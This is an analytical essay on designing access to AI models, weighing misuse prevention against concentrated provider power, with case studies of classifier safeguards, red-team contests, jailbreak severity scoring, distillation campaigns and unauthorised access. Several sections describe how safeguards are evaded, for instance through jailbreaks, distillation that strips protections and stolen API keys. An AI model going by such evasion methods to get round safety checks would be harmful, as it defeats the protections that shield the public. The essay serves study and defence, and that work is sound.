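# Misuse prevention and the dispersal of power in the design of access to AI models

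## What is the difference between hosting an AI model and releasing it?

A company that builds an AI model can host it, keeping the model on its own servers and answering requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Or it can release the model, so that anyone can download a copy and run it. A company that hosts its model can cut off dangerous users, watch for abuse and repair its protections when they fail, which is the main safety argument for hosting. But the same control lets the company, or a government acting through it, decide who may use the technology and for what. People who design access to AI models therefore have two conflicting aims, preventing misuse and keeping power over the technology from concentrating in a few hands.

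The company either keeps or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the parameters that a model uses to turn an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

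In hosted access, the weights stay on servers controlled by a provider, the company that runs the model and sets the terms of its use. The provider is usually, but not always, the company that trained the model. Users type into an app, or write software that sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and get the model's answer back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. In October 2026, for example, the French company Mistral put the weights of its Large 4 model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Nobody can now recall every copy. Hugging Face could delete the page, which would deter casual users, but a determined person could still get the model from someone who had saved or reposted it, as Bengio and colleagues point out for open-weight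 models in general. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the proprietary frontier by only 93 days (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

People often call such models "open source", mostly wrongly. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) keeps that term for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The missing data matter little for control, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

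### From internal use to downloadable weights

Developers have several options between keeping a model entirely in-house and letting anyone download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels. At the most closed level, only the developer's own staff can use the system, as with Google's image generator Imagen at the time. The next three levels are staged release, in which the developer opens the system up step by step; hosted access through a finished interface, as with the image generator Midjourney; and access through an API, on which outside developers can build their own products. The last two are downloadable weights and full openness, in which the developer also publishes the data and code.

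Staged release moves a model from restricted to open access in steps. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between the stages. Stability AI began hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

A developer also has to choose whether to admit only approved people, which is called gating access. Solaiman judged gating unreliable for downloads, because an approved researcher can send the file to a colleague. Gating works better with hosting, and the combination, vetted access, is now the most discussed middle option. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to ordinary subscribers, while Mythos 5 went only to a set of US organisations, after the US government approved their access.

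People may be allowed to use a model but lack the means to do so. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls a model available when its developer has released it, and accessible when people have the hardware and money to use it, can operate its interface, and find it useful, for instance because it works in their own language. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form, at an upfront cost of about $200,000 before servers, while ChatGPT needs only a browser. Ease of use also helps malicious people. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) mentions the attacker who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT.

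The price of hardware also means that hosting continues after a model's weights are published. A company can download open weights and sell access to them, as third parties do with Llama 3.1, and it then has much the same control over its customers as OpenAI has over its own. But a customer it turns away can go to another host of the same model or, with enough money, run the weights independently.

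### The three controls

A provider that hosts a model keeps three means of control that a publisher of weights gives up. How much misuse these controls prevent is a separate question from who holds them.

Revocation means ending a user's access. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Not all of the banned accounts belonged to would-be attackers, because Anthropic also bans people for breaking its commercial terms or living in a country it doesn't support.

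Usage monitoring is the recording and inspection of what users do. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests or answers for danger. A business can ask for an exemption, but OpenAI can refuse it or withdraw it for particular models. A provider can also monitor use without its staff reading the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or under encryption keys that only the customer holds, while automated software looks for patterns across many requests. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert and decides whether to act on it.

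Updatable safeguards are protections that the provider can change after release. Claude Fable 5 used to hand many biology questions to a less capable model as a precaution. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic adjusted the safeguards on the model, which was already in use, and cut these handovers by about 85 per cent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Updates can also tighten safeguards. After a global outcry over sexualised pictures of women and children, xAI stopped its Grok chatbot from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the restriction covered all users, including paying subscribers.

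Who holds each control depends on the form of access:

| Form of access | Who can revoke access | Who can monitor use | Who can update the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted, for vetted users | The provider, at times together with a government | The provider | The provider |
| Hosted, public app | The provider | The provider | The provider |
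| Hosted, public API | The provider; app builders, for their own customers | The provider, with exemptions at its discretion | The provider; app builders can add their own |
| Open weights on a third party's servers | The host, for its own service only | The host, for its own service only | The host, for its own service only |
| Weights sent to vetted users | No one, once the file is out | Only the recipient | The recipient, who can also remove them |
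| Open weights on the user's own machine | No one | Only the user | The user, who can also remove them |

Access to a model widens gradually along Solaiman's gradient, but the provider keeps its controls through every hosted form and loses them once the weights are released. The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it, whereas a host, as Bengio and colleagues note, can roll out a fix to every user.

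### Access to a tool instead of a copy

The case for developers keeping control of their models grew out of an older debate about publishing research. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, and pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where risk assessment before publication is normal. Machine-learning researchers were reluctant to hold back findings. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) wrote that the field shared its research freely to spread the benefits across society and to let scientists criticise and build on one another's work. Both sides saw the question as what information to share, when, and with whom.

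In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) thought this too narrow. A trained model is information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. It is also a tool that does something useful when run. The owner can let others use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

The argument for hosting a model instead of releasing it rests on the weakness of withholding information. Withholding works for facts, because the holder of a medical record can disclose one entry and keep another private. It works badly for know-how, because the same know-how serves good and bad ends, and no partial amount serves only the good ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they feared would often be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code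 needed to produce text, so users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A publisher also cannot take back a model that proves more dangerous than expected, or stop recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane calls the alternative to releasing a model "structured access", in which the developer lets people use an AI system through a controlled interface. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering the system or making their own version, for example by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of the old one. Limiting the number of queries makes distillation harder. Use controls do little on their own, because a person who has the weights can retrain the model to remove a safeguard.

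Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; those it banned, such as spam; and those it would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because every request passed through its servers. If an outside developer had promised a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions and then quietly let it answer anything, OpenAI could in principle have noticed from the prompts and cut the developer off. Shevlane also discussed building similar protections into software on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights, but thought them much harder to make secure.

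Hosting added a third choice to the publication debate, beside publishing a model and keeping it secret, and the developer can revise that choice. A company that hosts its model can later give more people access, or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. This control depends on the weights staying private. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, though they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

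### Misuse prevention and power dispersal

Shevlane expected the complaint that structured access centralises power in AI developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules developers apply. Judging that reply, or any other arrangement, requires more exact definitions of misuse prevention and the dispersal of power.

Misuse prevention means stopping people from deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. It does not cover accidents, faults in the model, or much of what providers police in practice, such as breaches of their commercial terms. No form of access prevents misuse completely, so the useful measure is how much harder it becomes for a malicious person to get help they could not get elsewhere.

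Power dispersal means that no single party can decide who may use a capability or on what terms. Because the definition concerns capabilities rather than individual models, a provider that shuts out a customer has little power over that customer if four rivals offer something equally good under their own rules. The provider has a great deal of power if only its model can do the job, and a government that can instruct all five providers has even more.

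The number of users doesn't show how widely power is dispersed, since a chatbot may serve hundreds of millions of people while one company sets the rules for all of them. Shevlane uses terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to make a similar point about open weights. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anybody else uses it. "Democratising" AI can mean that a wide range of people use the technology, or that its users collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. Publishing the weights promotes wide use but undermines collective decisions, since nobody can enforce them on people who have their own copy.

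Power can thus disperse through public weights, where nobody sets the terms, or through joint control, where several parties set them together and none can act alone. Both satisfy the definition, but only joint control leaves somebody who can refuse a would-be poisoner.

Researchers identified the conflict between preventing misuse and dispersing power well before chatbots became a mass product. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found it in the 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. Under one of its principles, restricting open access is prudent where misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Under another, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for fear of malicious use, a decision that some researchers supported and others dismissed as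 futile or as a way of creating hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya described the opposing dangers as "malicious use vs. concentration of power". Open research may reach people who want to do harm, and restricted research may leave a few wealthy groups and nations with disproportionate control over AI. Solaiman (2023) places the same tension at the centre of every decision about release.

Some people value openness for its own sake, and evidence will not change their minds. But Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most disagreement came from narrower beliefs. People disagree about how large each danger is. They also disagree about whether restriction works, since another group may soon release the same thing, though even a delay can give defenders time to prepare. In 2019 they also disagreed about whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon enough to justify building new procedures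 early. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, which goes a long way towards settling that last question. Whittlestone and Ovadya also thought that the concentration of power could be much reduced if established institutions governed release decisions, so that laboratories could not cite misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

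## How well do a provider's controls prevent misuse?

Claude Fable 5 is a good test case because Anthropic published detailed figures on the model's safeguards when it released it on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 and differs mainly in having classifiers that block or divert requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. If the classifiers fail, members of the public can use something close to Mythos 5.

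### One dangerous request

Suppose a stranger asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, a program that breaks into a computer through a software flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check. A probe, which monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier, and the two results together determine whether Fable 5 may answer.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that security professionals do every day but criminals also do, such as writing exploits. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly helps defenders, and benign use includes debugging and fixing known flaws. Anthropic tries to stop everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. As a safety margin,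 it also stops many low-risk and some benign requests, because it wants a request to look clearly safe before Fable 5 answers it. The stranger's request therefore fails whether it comes from a burglar or from a tester hired by the computer's owner.

The stranger may still get help from a weaker model. Anthropic's apps send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which has looser safeguards, and notify the user of the switch. Through the API, Anthropic refuses the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has opted in to the weaker model. This fallback denies the stranger a large advantage in building attacks but only a small one in reproducing known flaws. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, against 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. When the task was to reproduce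 known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 78.1 per cent.

Anthropic also retains all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' platforms, according to CMOtech UK. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* adds that the rule overrides earlier contracts that promised zero retention. Anthropic says it won't train models on the data. It keeps the data to spot attacks spread over many requests, find new jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) and reduce false alarms.

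Providers need to record attempts at misuse as well as block them, because repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If a classifier stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, but 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). That many attempts would stand out in the record, so the provider can close the account before one succeeds.

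*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report, describes one investigation. In May 2026, before the release of Fable 5, a classifier on an earlier model blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research at a military institute that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic looked further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

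The provider can also change the safeguards. Days after the release of Fable 5, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, which led the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic to suspend the model until 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier performs against new techniques. Anthropic also found that the jailbreak had exposed little, because every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in Amazon's report.

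### Attempts to break the safeguards

Before and during the launch, Anthropic had people attack the safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden tasks, because an attacker whose jailbreak works for only one task has to find a new one for the next.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest with rewards | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
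| Private contest with rewards | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 per cent of tasks completed |
| Three security firms | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours at one firm, about 10 days at another | Jailbreaks for several single tasks at one firm, none universal |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |

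Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, a result that The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and others repeated. Anthropic acknowledges that they spent most of those hours on Opus 4.8 with similar protection and could not automate their attacks through the API. Its automated attacker gives a cleaner comparison because it tried the same tasks on several models. It completed 73 per cent of them on Opus 4.7 and 57 per cent on Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, and 5 per cent on Fable 5.

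The safeguards work better against people who copy known jailbreaks than against experts who invent new ones. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful requests. The UK institute's staff developed a new jailbreak within hours, although it worked only on single questions at first. The institute called its findings interim and warned against using the time its staff took to compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to hold indefinitely, and plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

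Safeguards can block misuse but do so late. In a test of exploit-writing, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. An attacker might keep whatever the model produced before then, though the early steps of such work are often harmless on their own.

How much a jailbreak matters is harder to measure than whether it exists. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic describes the draft, raters score a jailbreak on four points:

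- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already at hand.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain, but one that finds it today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

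By this reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak was minor, and Anthropic judged it to be minor. But a government looking at the same report ordered export controls. A shared scale could narrow such disagreements, but a company that rates the failures of its own product has a reason to score them low, and the rule against lowering a rating applies only after the scores have been assigned. Who does the rating therefore matters when Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model.

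### What monitoring has caught

Total bans are a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and nearly eight times as many in the following six months. Outsiders can't tell whether the increase came from more abuse, better detection or the same people opening more accounts.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines a narrower but more informative sample of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 67.3 per cent used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move deeper through a network they had already entered, which takes more skill. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33 per cent of the users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the period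 and 56 per cent in the second. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the rise might partly reflect which cases the investigators could reconstruct.

The September threat report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and surveillance to fraud and weapons development. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that presented AI personas as human, and over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The operators in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos.

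Each provider sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that malicious users combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. After Anthropic's bans, the operator of the virology platform rebuilt it so that prompts Claude was likely to refuse went to a more permissive model.

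Undetected misuse leaves no record, so threat reports cover only the cases investigators found, and nobody knows what share of the total that is. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. Bengio and colleagues found that the harms from scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity is limited. The red-team tests are better evidence of how often safeguards fail, because the testers know how many attacks they made.

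The absence of known cyberattacks run on Fable 5 could mean that the safeguards stopped them, that attackers went elsewhere, or that Anthropic missed them. There is some evidence that attackers went elsewhere. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable 5's cyber abilities, gave up, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu worked for weeks with Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In both cases the controls pushed the activity onto less capable or less guarded models without ending it. This counts as some prevention if the weaker model helps less.

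Bans have a similar limit because they apply to accounts, and a determined person can get another one. Some attackers also use keys stolen from Anthropic's legitimate customers. One extortion group used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks, and a political hacker used only stolen keys for a month. The activity then appears in the provider's records under the key's owner.

### Why most alarms are false

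Suppose that a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 100 malicious requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. A classifier that detects 99 per cent of malicious requests, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, has these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious requests | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless requests | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

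The classifier catches nearly every malicious request, but only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct. Harmless requests are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct flags. The proportions are invented, but most flags will be wrong whenever misuse is rare and the false-alarm rate is much higher than the rate of misuse.

Screening in stages reduces false flags. If a second check with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, it would keep 98 of the malicious ones and about 1,000 of the harmless ones, so about 1 in 11 of the remaining flags would be correct. The real gain would be smaller because both checks examine the same conversation, so the second is more likely to flag a harmless request if the first did.

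How a provider should respond to flags depends on how many are wrong. Banning 100,000 people to stop 99 would be absurd, but sending 100,000 requests to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance. This fallback lets Anthropic tolerate more false alarms than it could if each one led to a ban. The Decoder reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions were rerouted at launch. Some account bans are also mistaken. About 1 in 10 appeals to Anthropic succeeded in the first half of 2026, and most banned users did not appeal.

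A provider that sets a stricter threshold for its classifier misses fewer attacks but blocks more honest users, and a looser threshold does the reverse. Only a better classifier reduces both errors. Anthropic's classifiers have improved. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the method cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In biology, however, Fable 5 at first handed over almost every query, because the company could not yet separate the dangerous ones.

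### When the request looks innocent

Even a better classifier cannot sort some requests, because attackers and defenders send the same ones. A security tester and a criminal hacker both want a working exploit. They differ in who they are and whether the computer's owner has given permission, and the prompt may not include either fact. In biology, too, beneficial work can involve dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

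The September report includes two cases of this kind. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. Painkillers were a stated goal, but the collection also covered targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through, as intended, because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe. Anthropic does not claim that either scientist meant harm, and it banned both accounts only for using Claude from regions it does not serve.

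Anthropic, which relies heavily on classifiers, has conceded that when a highly technical request doesn't reveal the user's intent, a classifier cannot allow beneficial uses while blocking harmful ones. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to vet the users. This means safeguards work best against a novice asking for something plainly dangerous and worst against a professional with a plausible project, who could do more with the answer.

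### Leaks around the controls

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent distillation, in which an outsider copies the model's abilities by training another model on a large number of its answers. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and more than 23 million over the same months to Moonshot. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

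Anthropic made these attributions itself, and the companies are its competitors. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the resulting models gained. But distillation undermines the controls in a way an ordinary jailbreak does not, because the new model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards and its owner decides what protections to add. Anthropic's research also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvested answers contain little about those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning. Blocking dangerous questions therefore doesn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic has responded with classifiers that detect distillation, identity checks on suspicious accounts, and summaries in place of the model's full reasoning, which are less useful for training.

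Each supplier or customer with access to a restricted model is another route by which unauthorised people can reach it. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too dangerous for general release and offered only to selected organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access that day and had used the model regularly since. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they had not used it for cybersecurity, and that Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The harm was apparently small, but the news report came two weeks after the announcement.

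A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, none of which worked. Anthropic is less confident that its controls would stop a government. In its System Card, it estimated that a sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

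Even controls that nobody evades lose their value once the same ability is available elsewhere. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that restricting Mythos "only buys time", since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly through distillation. The controls protect only during the capability gap, the time between a hosted model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. After that, someone who wants an exploit can download a model and run it with no classifier, no logging and no account that a provider could close.

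The delay is still useful if software owners use it to fix flaws, and Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could do this. But many owners take weeks or months to install a fix after its release, as Just Security points out, so a gap of a few months leaves them little time to spare.

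## Why do the same controls give the provider power over its users?

The software a provider uses to block attackers could just as easily turn away a customer it dislikes. It can refuse any kind of request that the provider can train a classifier to recognise. On Claude Fable 5, a policy that Anthropic wrote determines which requests the model may answer. The policy prohibits ransomware but not criticism of Anthropic, though nothing in the software would stop the company from prohibiting that too. Such changes don't take long. After the June 2026 jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks.

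The provider has more power over its users because it writes the rules, applies them and hears the complaints, and nobody else can overrule it. People who appeal against a ban by Anthropic, for instance, appeal to Anthropic. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this kind of arrangement private governance. A company's terms of service can define what research it permits, what content it accepts, how long it keeps data and when it suspends an account. Legally these are private business decisions, but their effects can resemble those of rules about who may use a road or a public square.

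Users also know little about how the provider applies its rules. They can read the usage policy, but a classifier decides which requests to refuse, and providers have good reason to keep its exact workings secret from attackers. Users don't always know when the service changes, either. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5 at launch passed requests to a weaker model without notifying the user if they looked like distillation, and Anthropic made the switch visible two days later, after AI researchers objected. Without such a notice, users can't tell whether the provider is holding back or the model is bad at the task.

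This power matters more when the user relies heavily on the service. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes loses little when the provider closes the account. A company that has fitted its data, workflows, security processes and staff training to one provider may face large costs in moving to another. Marciniak considers the danger greatest when four conditions coincide: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can review them effectively. The provider's size is not among these conditions, so a large company whose customers can appeal and leave may have less power over them than a small one with a unique product.

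### What prevention needs from each control

A provider can't prevent misuse without some power over its users. The trouble is the surplus, or discretion, which is the ability to refuse, watch or change a service for reasons other than preventing misuse. Each of the three controls provides some:

| Control | What misuse prevention needs | What the provider can also do |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | End an account quickly on evidence of serious misuse, and recognise the same person under a new name | Cut off rivals, critics or a whole country, with or without giving a reason |
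| Usage monitoring | Spot dangerous patterns across many requests, and keep the evidence long enough to investigate | Learn customers' business plans, legal troubles or political views, and use them or pass them on |
| Updatable safeguards | Block a new jailbreak within days, without explaining the fix to attackers | Lower the quality of service for chosen users, steer answers on contested subjects, or hamper work that competes with its own |

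One way to test whether preventing misuse requires a particular power is to ask what an attacker would gain if the provider lost it. If a provider had to give a reason for every ban, and an outside body could later reverse it, a would-be poisoner would gain very little because the ban would still take effect at once. But if the outside body had to approve each ban beforehand, the poisoner could keep working while it deliberated. Prevention therefore requires that the provider be able to act immediately, even if an outside body can later overrule it.

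A rule that the provider may search its logs only for misuse would not weaken prevention, whereas a ban on all logging would hide attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's planned system of automated monitoring suggests that a provider can do much of its monitoring without staff reading the content, though OpenAI would still decide how to respond to an alert. Advance warning of a new classifier would help attackers prepare. A notice that a request has gone to a weaker model also shows attackers that they have set off an alarm, but Anthropic now gives that notice even for suspected distillation, so it presumably finds this acceptable.

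Some of the trade-off is built in, however. Whoever protects a hosted model must be able to stop a request before anyone else has reviewed it, see enough of the traffic to judge it, and change the protections without warning. They must also decide who counts as a defender, because attackers and defenders can phrase their requests identically. A written standard can narrow that judgement but not eliminate it, and judgements about people leave more room for favouritism than judgements about ransomware. This part of the trade-off will probably grow as models improve, since Anthropic already wants to vet users before giving them access to the most advanced biological abilities.

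The rest of the provider's power comes from giving every role to one company. Buytaert (2026) points out in *Responsibility follows control* that the provider of a closed model typically keeps the weights, controls access and decides when to update the service, whereas open weights split similar roles among the developer, the site that distributes the file and the companies that build products with it. A hosted model could also have several controllers, although dividing control creates other difficulties.

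### Why good conduct is not enough

If a provider has all this discretion but never abuses it, its users have lost no freedom on one common view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On this view, people are free as long as others don't interfere with them. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican idea of freedom, disagrees. A standard example in the republican tradition is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order or raises a whip. The slave still isn't free, because the master could start interfering at any moment.

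Pettit calls this condition domination. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) and *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) both give his definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices whenever it pleases and without penalty.

Interference here means a more or less intentional attempt to worsen somebody's choices. Whether refusing to serve someone worsens their choices depends on the starting point, which Pettit says the context determines. If a provider turns down a stranger who applies for an account, it could argue fairly well that it has only left them without something they had no right to. That argument is weak when the provider closes, without warning, the account of a company that has built its product on the provider's API.

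Domination also comes in degrees. The provider has little power over a programmer who could quickly switch to an equally good model, and comparing that programmer to a slave would be silly. A laboratory that needs the only model able to do a certain analysis is in a much weaker position, even if the provider has never refused it anything. In Pettit's image, which Hamilton quotes, freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty.

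People who depend on someone else for access adjust their behaviour in advance. Hamilton gives an example from advertising, in which a man shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise. Similarly, a biologist might avoid asking a model about toxins for fear of losing their account. The provider would have no record of a refusal, so its statistics would not show the problem.

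Pettit's account condemns power only when it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing controls it, so it doesn't condemn every refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes two views of what counts as control. On the procedural view, effective rules that everyone concerned knows must reliably constrain the power. On the democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly. In Pettit's example of control, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob may refuse to return the key tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions.

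A provider that blocks ransomware under a published rule could pass the procedural test if it couldn't rewrite the rule whenever it became inconvenient, but most providers can. The democratic test is harder to pass, because even an excellent rule fails it if the provider alone wrote it. Neither test requires fixed rules for every case. For example, Congress leaves much to the judgement of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and republicans can accept this as long as the bank remains answerable for the goals it is meant to serve.

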